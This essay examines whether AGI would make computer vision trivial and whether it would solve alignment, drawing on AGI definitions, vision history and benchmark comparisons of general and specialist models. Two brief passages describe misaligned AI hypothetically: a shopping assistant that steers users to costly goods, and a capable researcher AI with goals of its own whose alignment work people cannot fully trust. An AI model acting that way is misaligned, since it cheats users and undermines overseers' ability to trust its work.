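# Would AGI make narrow problems such as computer vision trivial, and would it settle alignment too?

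## What does it mean to say that AGI would make vision trivial?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Computer vision is the branch of AI that gets information about the world from images and video, such as the characters on a number plate or the distance to a pedestrian. A common argument is that people see without effort and also write the software that lets machines see, so a system that can do whatever people can do could do both. Researchers would then no longer need to work on vision as a separate problem. Some people extend the argument to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. They reason that if an AGI can do anything, it can also solve alignment.

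Whether any of this works depends a good deal on what "AGI", "vision" and "trivial" mean.

### The basic terms

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that Legg co-wrote. Researchers still have not agreed on one definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten equally weighted parts of cognition, including visual processing. Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition, one of several listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires much more, that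 a system perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a financial test, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of test because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

Whether an AGI must be good at vision depends on whether the definition requires ability at most tasks or all of them. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme, as summarised in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), calls a general system "competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and "expert" if it performs at the 90th. A competent system could therefore still be poor at vision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade generality by how much of human cognition a system covers, and their top two grades are a majority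 of the domains and all of them. An everyday picture of an AGI is a remote worker who can take on any desk job in a company, such as the accounts one week and the building plans the next, and who learns whatever is unfamiliar.

A narrow task has a fixed kind of input and output, such as outlining every car in a photograph. A specialist model, such as the number-plate reader at a car-park barrier, is one that engineers design or train for a single narrow task or a small family of them. Specialists can be extremely good. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a narrow system with "virtuoso" performance. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the traditional sign of narrowness is that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system when its context or job changes slightly.

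A general model can follow instructions to do many kinds of tasks. For example, a phone assistant that translates a menu, drafts a letter and identifies a plant in a photo runs on a general model. Such a model is not necessarily an AGI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places a "broad" category between narrow and general for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. A general model has absorbed a task when it does the task as well as the specialist models for it.

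Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Alignment is whether what it tries to do is what its developers, its users or people at large want. A locksmith's skill at opening doors is a capability, but whether he opens only the doors he should is a question of alignment. Because the three groups can want different things, calling a system "aligned" requires saying whose wishes it follows. A shopping assistant that steers buyers towards the most expensive kettle may suit the shop that commissioned it and cheat the person using it.

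Burnell and colleagues build the same distinction into their tests. Their ten faculties cover what a system can do. They class alignment with human values and willingness to take risks as "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do, and leave those for separate study. So a system could outscore every human on all ten faculties without anyone having measured its alignment. High capability and alignment might still occur together in practice, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

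### What computer vision comprises

In the standard textbook *Computer Vision*, Szeliski (2022) explains that vision is difficult because it is an inverse problem. Forward models in physics and computer graphics compute a picture from given objects, lights and a camera. Vision has to work out the scene from the picture, which doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

A single image doesn't determine how far away an object is. In the simplest model of a camera with focal length *f*, a point at sideways position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* appears in the image at (*fX/Z*, *fY/Z*). Doubling *X*, *Y* and *Z* doesn't move the image point, so a car four metres away can produce the same outline as a half-size model at two metres. Brightness is ambiguous in a similar way. Szeliski reproduces an illusion in which a "white" square in shadow and a "black" square in the light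 have exactly the same intensity on the page. Choosing between the possible scenes requires something besides the pixels, such as a physical model, a set of probabilities or learning from many examples.

The field is wide. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Foundations of Computer Vision*, report that they meant to write a large book with good coverage of it and found it too large for that. Six families of task make up much of the work:

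| Task | What the system returns | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The name or category of what is in the image | Reading a handwritten postal code |
| Detection | The position of each object, often as a box | A camera finding faces to focus on |
| Segmentation | Which pixels belong to which object or category | Cutting a person out of a holiday photograph |
| Depth | The distance to each visible surface | A phone drawing a virtual chair behind a real table |
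| Tracking | Where the same thing moves from frame to frame | Fitting a computer-generated dinosaur into film footage |
| Restoration | A cleaner version of the image | Taking the grain out of a picture from a dark room |

This table includes tasks that human eyes and brains don't do. Burnell and colleagues' inventory of human visual abilities includes recognising and locating objects, judging depth, detecting motion, counting and following a scene, but not restoring a damaged picture. People can see that one car is nearer than another, but they can't write down the distance to each of a million points by looking. The fact that people can see therefore covers only part of computer vision. For the rest, the argument depends on the other half of the claim, that people can build systems that do these tasks.

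### The summer of 1966

Szeliski writes that people outside the field often underestimate how hard computer vision is. Several early AI researchers did too, thinking that "visual input" would be an easy step on the way to the harder problems of reasoning and planning. The usual example is a story that in 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked an undergraduate, Gerald Jay Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw.

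The surviving plan is more careful than the story suggests. In *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo dated 7 July, Papert (1966) assigned summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching those descriptions against a stored vocabulary. A cylinder, for example, would be a smooth convex face beside a four-edged one with two parallel straight sides and two parallel curved ones. Papert divided the job so that people could work independently, with some writing functions for colour and texture while others found connected regions or traced boundaries.

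For July he asked the group only to analyze scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a uniform surface on each face and a plain background. In August the group was to move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

In *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a laboratory mailing list, Turk (2016) reports that Minsky told a class the group was "not so naïve" and had a specific early project in mind, far short of general object recognition. That seems to be the right reading of the memo, but the timetable was still badly off, since it allowed only weeks to get from plain blocks to cups. The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still describes the group's vision work in detail, including some from as late as February 1970. According to Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell University,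 what progress the field had made by the mid-1970s, after a decade of hard work, was mostly in toy "blocks worlds" and much less in natural scenes.

The pioneers expected to solve vision first and then move on to reasoning. According to the AGI argument, general reasoning ability will come first and bring vision with it. The mistake of 1966 doesn't refute that argument, but it does give some reason to ask what exactly would become easy, and for whom.

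### Three meanings of "trivial"

A foundry might X-ray its steel castings to look for defects, which is one of the industrial uses on Szeliski's list. "AGI makes this trivial" could mean any of the following.

- The AGI does the task itself. The foundry sends it each X-ray, and it marks the crack.
- The AGI builds a system that does the task. It gathers example images, trains and tests a small specialist model, and the foundry runs that model.
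- The task becomes so cheap and dependable that nobody needs to research it. Foundries buy crack-finding the way they buy light bulbs.

An AGI might be able to build a good vision system without being able to do the same task well itself. Burnell and colleagues point out that a correct answer is often not enough, because a self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly as well as accurately. An AGI that needed ten seconds for each image might inspect castings as well as any human. It would be too slow to drive a car, but it could still write a fast program for one. An AGI that handled only text and code could in principle build a good vision system without being able to see at all. Vision would also have to be cheap to count as trivial. If using the AGI costs five dollars an image, researchers still have a reason to look for a method that costs a fraction of a cent.

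Hendrycks and colleagues separate three kinds of AI along much the same lines. Their AGI has the abilities of a well-educated adult. "Recursive AI" can do all AI research and development without people, which would include making vision systems. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than human workers. They allow that such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so having one does not imply having the others. They also leave specialised professional knowledge out of their definition of AGI. A system that only just met that definition could tell a cup from a hammer, as most adults can, but might fail to recognise a flaw in a steel casting on an X-ray.

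Tools blur the line between doing a task and building something to do it. Suppose an AGI segments a photograph by calling a segmentation program that human engineers wrote years earlier. It is then unclear whether the AGI did the task. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot see or separate the parts. They accept that this is awkward, a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent on being handed a calculator. The question hardly matters to a user who only wants the car outlined, but it matters a lot to anyone asking whether specialist vision research is still worth doing, because the AGI's success in this case depends on that research.

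### The argument in steps, and its extension to alignment

The argument about vision is short:

1. An AGI can do any cognitive work that people can do.
2. People can see, and people can build vision systems; both are cognitive work.
3. So an AGI can see, and it can build vision systems.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 1 is true by definition if an AGI must be able to do *all* human cognitive tasks. If it only has to do *most* of them, the premise needs a further argument, perhaps that vision is AI-complete, which informally means that it is as hard as building human-level AI.

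Premise 2 is ambiguous because "people" could mean individuals or people collectively. Almost any adult can see, but modern computer vision took a large field several decades to produce. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly compare an AI with a well-educated individual, not with everyone's combined knowledge and skill. On their definition, an AGI might match any one vision engineer, or only an educated layman, without matching the whole profession.

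Step 3 also covers only whether an AGI can do the task and build a system for it. It leaves out price, so it does not yet establish that vision research would become pointless. It also leaves out the years before an AGI exists, when someone may still want the castings inspected.

The extension to alignment adds two lines:

4. People can work on alignment.
5. So an AGI can solve alignment too.

Here the verb changes from *work on* in the premise to *solve* in the conclusion. If people can work on alignment, premise 1 implies that an AGI can work on it too. To conclude that an AGI would solve it, we must also assume that it would succeed where people have not yet succeeded, perhaps because it thinks faster, runs in many copies or is better at research. That assumption may well be true. The vision argument relies on it less, since people have already built vision systems that work.

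"Solve" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a sufficiently capable system would itself be aligned, understanding what people want and acting on that understanding. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, directly contradicts this. "Solve" could also mean that an AGI would do the alignment research, finding methods that developers could then use on it or its successors. Researchers call that plan automated alignment research.

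This distinction only partly resembles the one between seeing and building a vision system. A system can see on request, whereas being aligned concerns what the system is trying to do, so it counts as a propensity under Burnell and colleagues' distinction.

The two claims need separate tests, because either could be true without the other. A system might share its users' goals but be a mediocre researcher, or it might be a brilliant researcher with goals of its own. In the second case, people would have to decide how far to rely on alignment work from a system whose own alignment was still in doubt. Testing whether capable systems are aligned means looking at what they try to do as their abilities grow. Testing whether they could do alignment research means looking at the quality of their work and at whether people can tell good work from bad.

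## Does general intelligence guarantee the ability to see?

If an AGI only has to do most human cognitive work, it isn't obvious that it would also be able to see. AI researchers once had a reason to think it might, because they suspected that building a machine that saw as well as a person would require building general intelligence.

### Vision as an "AI-complete" problem

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computation. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, even if it has no quick way to find them. For example, it is easy to check that an exam timetable never gives a student two exams at once, but finding such a timetable can be very hard.

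A reduction is a way of turning one problem into another. For example, exam timetabling can be turned into a colouring problem by drawing a dot for each exam and joining two dots if any student sits both. The dots must then be coloured so that no joined pair matches, using only as many colours as there are time slots. A fast method for colouring dots therefore gives a fast method for timetabling exams. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them.

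By analogy, solving an AI-complete problem would bring human-level AI with it. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, gives the example of "The Vision Problem", defined as building a system that can see as well as a human. According to the entry, vision looked like a self-contained module, but every attempt to solve it had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" it seemed to need. For instance, a dark patch on a road could be a shadow, a puddle or a hole, and a driver tells which partly by remembering whether it has rained. This judgement stayed in the glossary from 1991 to 2003, with only the year changed.

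In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy tried to define the slang term "AI-complete" mathematically. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes a string of symbols and returns the answer that the best human mind for the job would give. An AI problem is anything this oracle can solve. It is AI-complete if every other AI problem reduces to it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed to convert one problem into the other grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

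His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Any problem that a person can answer could come up as a question in the test, so every AI problem reduces to it. Every AI problem also reduces to speech understanding, since software can read any written question aloud, but not to chess, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question.

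Yampolskiy lists vision only among the "probably" AI-complete problems. The trick he uses for speech would seem to work for vision too, since one can photograph a written question, but only if "vision" includes answering that question. A system that returns outlines of cars can't do that. In a 1992 encyclopedia entry that Yampolskiy quotes, Stuart Shapiro likewise says that vision needs general intelligence if we take "interpreting" an image "broadly enough".

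The notion of AI-completeness has stayed informal in large part because "see as well as a human" isn't a precise problem like colouring dots, and a human isn't a precise component of a computation. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a person. A 2003 definition counted a problem as hard if no current program solved it and the AI community agreed that it was hard. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI-Complete* entry, people still mostly use the term to convey that a problem is difficult in a qualitative way.

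Even if vision were AI-complete, that wouldn't show that an AGI could see. According to the Jargon File, human-level sight *requires* general intelligence, but the AGI argument works only if general intelligence is *enough* for sight. Reading English requires knowing the alphabet, but plenty of children know the alphabet and can't read.

The history of vision systems counts against the Jargon File's claim, at least for the simpler parts of vision. According to Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, algorithms matched people in the 2010s at marking each cat in a photograph. Those algorithms couldn't hold a conversation or plan a holiday. It seems fair to reply that finding cats was never the whole of the Vision Problem, but good vision systems still arrived without AGI. This doesn't affect the AGI argument, because an ability that can exist without general intelligence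 might still come with it.

### What a perfect solution to one task would give

Michael Nielsen discusses the same issue without the formalism in *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of rough notes on his website Cognitive Medium. He imagines that researchers could skip ahead a few decades and solve one class of problem perfectly, and asks what else they could then do.

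Nielsen points out that a perfect image classifier, which names what is in any picture, wouldn't necessarily make it possible to segment an image. Cutting a photograph into thousands of overlapping pieces and classifying each would show roughly where any cats are, but not which pixels belong to which cat when two are curled up together. A good method for segmenting still images might also fail on video. Nielsen has watched objects flicker in and out when such methods are run frame by frame, and the methods have particular trouble when one object passes in front of another.

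Nielsen makes the point more generally with a machine that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Such a machine might have to understand the mathematics, but nobody could ask it a question or get it to prove a theorem, because it only turns text in one language into text in another. He concludes that "interface matters" and that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete.

An AGI has a much wider interface than a translation machine, since people can give it new tasks in words. But it might still reason well about a scene and have trouble extracting the scene from the pixels. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes something like this in that year's models. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns, the models did worse than most people when working from the images. Given the same problems as text descriptions,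 the top models scored 15 to 40 points better and beat most people. An engineer also found that models did much worse on a set of logic puzzles when the grids were enlarged, a change that left the logic the same and that a person would hardly notice.

Khoja and Hiscott infer that the remaining weakness was probably in perception rather than reasoning. The comparison supports them, although whoever writes the text description has already decided which features of the picture matter, and that decision is part of the reasoning. Later models may well have closed the gap, but this is still a case of strong reasoning and weak sight in the same system.

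### Whether sight is part of AGI by definition

People blind from birth reason, learn languages, hold jobs and raise children. They are clearly generally intelligent, so general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't include sight.

Hendrycks and colleagues give visual processing 10 of the 100 points in their AGI score. Perception, such as recognising objects and noticing what is odd in a picture, is worth 4 points, and generating images and short videos is worth 3. Visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube, is worth 2, and scanning a complicated picture, such as a maze, is worth 1. They gave GPT-4 no points for vision and GPT-5 four, two each for perception and generation.

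On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a system without sight can't qualify. It would lose the 10 points for vision and some others too, because some of the tests of memory and speed also use pictures. A blind mathematician would fail for the same reason. They say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors, and they leave out touch and movement for that reason, but someone who can't see the test pictures would still lose points.

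They also accept that weighting the ten abilities equally is one choice among many, and that a total can hide a crippling weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies this point to memory and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same components with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them, so one very low score sharply lowers the result. The same GPT-5 results for visual processing come to 40 out of 100 with an ordinary weighted average and about 1 with the weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero on visual reasoning and scanning.

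Writing sight into the definition makes "an AGI can see" true in the way that "a bachelor is unmarried" is true. It gives no reason to expect that a system will start to see as it gets better at reasoning. It only means that developers can't call their system an AGI until somebody has made its vision work. Khoja and Hiscott, who worked on the definition or with its authors, list visual processing among the largest remaining challenges and expect ordinary research and engineering to deal with it. On this definition, some vision research has to be done before AGI exists, so AGI can't save people from doing it.

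### Moravec's paradox

There is also an old argument that sight should be one of the last abilities machines acquire. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. He attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. People are still bad at abstract thought because it is much newer, perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

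Erdil thinks this is roughly right but incomplete, since basic communication is old too and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Both conditions hold for sight. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain perhaps 100 terabytes, so evolution can't have written the skill directly into the genes. It could instead improve the eyes and the way the brain learns.

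Erdil also thinks the paradox surprises people because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. Seeing looks easy because almost everybody does it about equally well, while mathematics looks hard because a great mathematician is far more productive than an average one. He predicts that AI will automate much of mathematics, software engineering and research before it automates plumbing or surgery, though he calls all of this speculative.

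Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), on the site AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring an image's brightness, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will seem to support the paradox whether or not it holds across all tasks.

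Vision is his best example. People cited it as proof of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that advance before Moravec's book appeared, but they lacked suitable hardware until they began using graphics processors. Anyone who used the paradox in 2010 to forecast the next few years of vision research would have been badly wrong.

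Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to use Moravec's paradox as a forecasting rule. The paradox still supports a weaker lesson, that a machine's success at tasks people find hard isn't much evidence that it can do the tasks they find easy. This weakens the casual argument that a system clever enough for advanced mathematics must be able to spot a cracked casting. But it gives no reason to think that an AGI could never see. Moravec's claim is about how much work each ability takes and which comes sooner, and brains prove that physical machinery can do both kinds of task.

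### Limits that no intelligence removes

Some failures of vision have nothing to do with how clever the viewer is. By the simple camera formula, *x* = *fX/Z*, an object's width in the image is its real width times the focal length, divided by its distance. With a 50 mm lens, an object 2 m wide at a distance of 10 m makes an image

50 mm × 2 / 10 = 10 mm

wide. An object 4 m wide at 20 m makes an image

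50 mm × 4 / 20 = 10 mm

wide. A viewer who has only that width to go on can't tell which object it was, and a superintelligent one can't either.

Prior knowledge or another measurement helps. If the object is a family car seen from behind, 2 m is far more likely than 4 m, and programs that estimate depth from a single photograph depend on regularities like this. Alternatively, the viewer can take a second photograph from half a metre to the side. The nearer object then shifts by 50 × 0.5 / 10 = 2.5 mm in the image, and the farther one by only 1.25 mm. This works only if the viewer knows how far the camera moved, because if it had moved a metre, the farther object would also have shifted by 2.5 mm. An AGI could be very good at knowing what cars look like and at asking for the second photograph, but it would still need either the prior knowledge or the extra measurement.

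Low resolution also destroys information. Suppose a distant number plate covers three grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades. Those pixels have about 17 million possible combinations of shades, but there are about 78 billion possible plates of seven letters and digits, so on average more than 4,000 plates share each combination. A restoration program can produce a sharp, plausible plate, but it can't reliably recover the one that was there.

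The amount of computation required is a different kind of limit. In the late 1980s John Tsotsos, a computer scientist now at York University in Toronto, studied the problem of finding a target pattern in an image without using knowledge of the target to guide the search. Looking for a hexagon among the stars is a similar problem, since any handful of stars might form one. In the worst case a program has to consider every subset of the pixels, and an image with *P* pixels has 2<sup>*P*</sup> subsets. An image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take around 40 trillion years to check at a billion subsets a second.

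People find their keys much faster than that, so Tsotsos concluded that the brain isn't solving the general problem. He proved that knowing something simple about the target, such as its size, can reduce the work so that it grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Considering only compact patches also reduces the candidates in the 10-by-10 image to about a thousand. Other researchers have pointed to faster methods that give approximate answers. An AGI could use all these shortcuts, as people do. It would then be good at the searches that come up in practice, but it would not be guaranteed to do well on every possible search.

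David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem sounds even more discouraging. Averaged over every possible way of labelling images, all learning methods do equally well on images they haven't seen. Suppose a program has learned from a thousand photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat" and now gets a new one. For every possible labelling in which the new photograph is a cat, there is another with the same labels for the thousand examples in which the new photograph is not a cat. If every labelling is equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right.

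The usual reply is that real images and labellings are nothing like random draws. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, solid objects stay in one piece, and a slightly altered picture of a cat is nearly always still a picture of a cat. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels, by contrast, looks like television static. A learner that relies on these regularities can do far better than chance. The reply succeeds, so the theorem is no obstacle to an AGI that can see. But the learner has to get the regularities from images or from people who already know them. No system could deduce from logic alone what a flaw in a steel casting looks like on an X-ray.

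### Which kind of "trivial" the argument supports

Unless the definition of AGI includes sight at the level the job needs, the argument doesn't guarantee that an AGI would mark the cracks in the foundry's X-rays itself. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't include sight at that level. An AGI that met their definition would probably learn to read X-rays, as a bright adult can, but that is a prediction about learning and doesn't follow from the definition.

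The argument is stronger when it claims that an AGI could *build* a crack-finding system. People have built working vision systems, so building one is cognitive work that humans can do. Even an AGI that can't see could test its program against castings that the foundry has cut open. It would need example images, and it would have to match the whole vision profession rather than one educated adult, perhaps by running as many copies of itself as the profession has members for a long time. Yampolskiy doesn't count programming as an AI-complete problem, because people can describe programs that none of them knows how to write. His scheme therefore suggests that human-level ability doesn't guarantee the ability to build vision systems that no human has managed to build.

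The argument doesn't show that finding cracks would become so cheap and reliable that nobody needs to research it. Its premises don't cover how much inspection by an AGI would cost or how many cracks it may miss, and a foundry would want to know both before closing its inspection department.

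## How much of computer vision can general models already do?

Many general models accept images, whether or not any of them counts as an AGI, and researchers have tested them against specialist models. If a general model can already do a task, nobody needs to argue about whether an AGI could. Four studies from July 2025 to September 2026 compare general and specialist models on standard vision tasks. The general models lose on every task in the earliest study and win about as often as they lose in the latest.

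The comparison is difficult because many general models answer only in text. Segmentation needs a label for every pixel, and a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million. Researchers therefore need a way to get these labels from a model through text, and a poor method can make the model look worse at vision than it is.

Many of the scores below use "intersection over union" (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the cat in a photograph covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels, 80 of them on the cat. The two regions together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. Researchers often average the IoU over categories or objects to get a "mean IoU" and multiply it by 100.

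### Vision as a series of questions

Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL tested seven general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025). They had noticed that such models are fairly good at naming what is in a picture, so they broke other vision tasks into many small questions about naming or comparing, a method they call prompt chaining.

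To locate a sheep, their program cuts the photograph into a three-by-three grid and asks the model whether each of the nine cells contains any part of a sheep. It throws away the empty cells and repeats the process on what remains, with a finer grid near the edges, until only the sheep is left.

For segmentation, a simple clustering program that cannot recognise objects first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into patches. The model then names what is in each patch, using the patch itself, its surroundings and the whole image. For depth, the model compares pairs of patches and picks the one farther away. The program combines these answers into one ranking, much as chess players can be ranked from the results of their games.

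The chain limits how well any model can do. For example, a patch that covers part of a cat and part of a sofa still gets only one label. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore put the specialists' answers through the same chain, to separate errors caused by the method from errors caused by the model. They also gave the models a blank image to see how well they could do by guessing.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Specialist | Specialist through the chain |
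|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object (ImageNet), % correct | 77.2 | 90.9 | not needed |
| Detection, average precision | 60.6 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Segmentation, mean IoU | 44.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Finding the rest of an object from one point, mean IoU | 59.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Depth, rank correlation with the true order | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

None of the general models matched the specialists on any task. The chain accounts for almost none of the gap in detection, since it lowered the specialist's score by about one point and GPT-4o scored 29 points below that. It accounts for about a third of the gap in depth. A blank image produced a depth correlation of 0.25, because the models tend to rate whatever is higher in a picture as farther away, which is often correct.

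GPT-4o's detection score depended heavily on how it was prompted. The score was 60.6, but it fell to 17.7 when the researchers asked directly for the coordinates of each box. Anyone who tried only the direct question would have badly underestimated what the model could see.

The models were weaker at geometry than at naming things. On the direction that surfaces face, GPT-4o's correlation with the truth along the left–right axis was −0.14, because models often confused surfaces facing left with surfaces facing right. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did better on geometry and judged 74% of the depth pairs correctly, against 71% for GPT-4o. But it named only 56% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so stronger reasoning did not bring stronger recognition with it. (Part of that low score came from showing it many pictures at once.)

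The samples were small, with 500 images for segmentation and 100 for depth, and the models are now old. Ramachandran and colleagues expected later models to close most of the gap by training directly on these tasks and producing visual output. At the time, GPT-4o could already generate images, but it added objects that weren't in the photograph and moved others out of place.

### Asking a video generator

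In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used video outputs instead of text answers. They gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, then looked at the eight-second video it produced. To get the edges in a photograph, they asked for every edge to turn into a black outline and for the objects to fade away. To segment it, they asked for a different flat colour over each object.

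This was a zero-shot test, meaning nobody had trained Veo on examples of the tasks. According to Wiedemer and colleagues, removing noise is the only perceptual task on their list that such a generator explicitly learns. They made 18,384 videos covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored.

Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, against 0.90 for the best specialist. Some of its edge maps were more detailed than the official answers, so it lost points for correctly tracing foliage that the human annotators had left out. It reached a mean IoU of 0.74 on segmentation, behind Meta's specialist model SAM 2. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised its score from 0.66 to 0.74, possibly because the training videos contained a lot of green-screen footage.

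These scores are generous. The segmentation test used 50 easy images with one to three large objects, and the 0.74 comes from the best frame in any of ten videos, which a user can't identify without already having the right answer. Allowing ten attempts also raises puzzle scores a lot. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. But a generator that succeeded on one attempt in seven would solve about 79% within ten, since 1 − (6/7)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.79.

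The video model may not be responsible for some of the successes either. Google's interface uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing among three answers when the change was a reflection or rotation.

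So Veo 3 hadn't replaced specialized models for edge detection or segmentation. Still, training it to generate video gave it a fair amount of visual ability that nobody had specifically trained it for. This supports part of the AGI argument, although the ability came from training on a great many videos rather than from reasoning well.

### Drawing the answer in colours

Wiedemer and colleagues likened Veo 3 to a language model that has not yet had "instruction-tuning", which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) instruction-tuned Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, and named the result Vision Banana.

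Vision Banana gives every answer as a picture in an agreed colour code. If the instruction is to segment the skateboard in pure yellow, a simple program extracts the answer by collecting the pixels close to that colour. For several categories, the instruction lists a colour for each, and the program assigns each pixel to the nearest listed colour. When the user wants every dog marked separately, the number of colours needed isn't known in advance, so the model chooses the colours and the program clusters the pixels by colour.

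Depth needs a more careful code, because distances have no upper limit and colours do. Gabeur and colleagues first squeeze a distance of *d* metres into a number between 0 and 1. With the settings that they chose, their formula comes to

*f*(*d*) = 1 − 1/(1 + *d*/10)<sup>2</sup>.

They then use this number as a position along a path of colours that runs from black to white. A surface 10 metres away gets *f* = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, so the nearest ten metres take up three quarters of the path. The metre between 1 m and 2 m takes up about 13%, while the fifty metres between 50 m and 100 m take up only about 2%. This suits robotics, where the distance to a cup in front of the robot matters more than the distance to the far end of the street. Because each colour on the path stands for exactly one distance, the program can turn the drawing back into metres.

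To tune the generator, the team mixed a small proportion of vision examples into its ordinary training data. They used no training images from the datasets they would test on, and the labels came from Google's own models and from computer-generated scenes. After tuning, Vision Banana was about as good at ordinary image generation as before. Human judges preferred its pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time.

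Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already had the visual knowledge and that the tuning mainly taught it the format. That seems likely, though even a small proportion of a very large training set could be many examples.

On segmentation, it matters which competitors one allows:

| Test | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the dataset | Best rival trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
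| Cityscapes: label street scenes | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| RefCOCOg: find the object that a phrase describes | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| ReasonSeg: work out which object is meant, then find it | 79.3 (with Gemini) | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| SA-Co/Gold: mark every example of a named thing, if any | 47.5 (with Gemini) | 24.6 | 61.2 |

Vision Banana beats every model in the middle column. That column includes SAM 3, the latest Segment Anything model, on every test except SA-Co/Gold, where SAM 3 had trained on the dataset and scored 54.1 by itself. But specialists trained on the relevant dataset beat Vision Banana by 10 to 14 points on three of the four tests. They lose only on ReasonSeg, where much of the difficulty is in understanding the question, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did for Vision Banana.

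Both comparisons are fair, but which one applies depends on whether the user has labelled examples. A town that wants to label its street photographs and has no labelled examples can't train a specialist model, so the zero-shot comparison applies. A car maker with thousands of labelled street scenes can train one, and using Vision Banana instead would lower its score on Cityscapes by 14 points.

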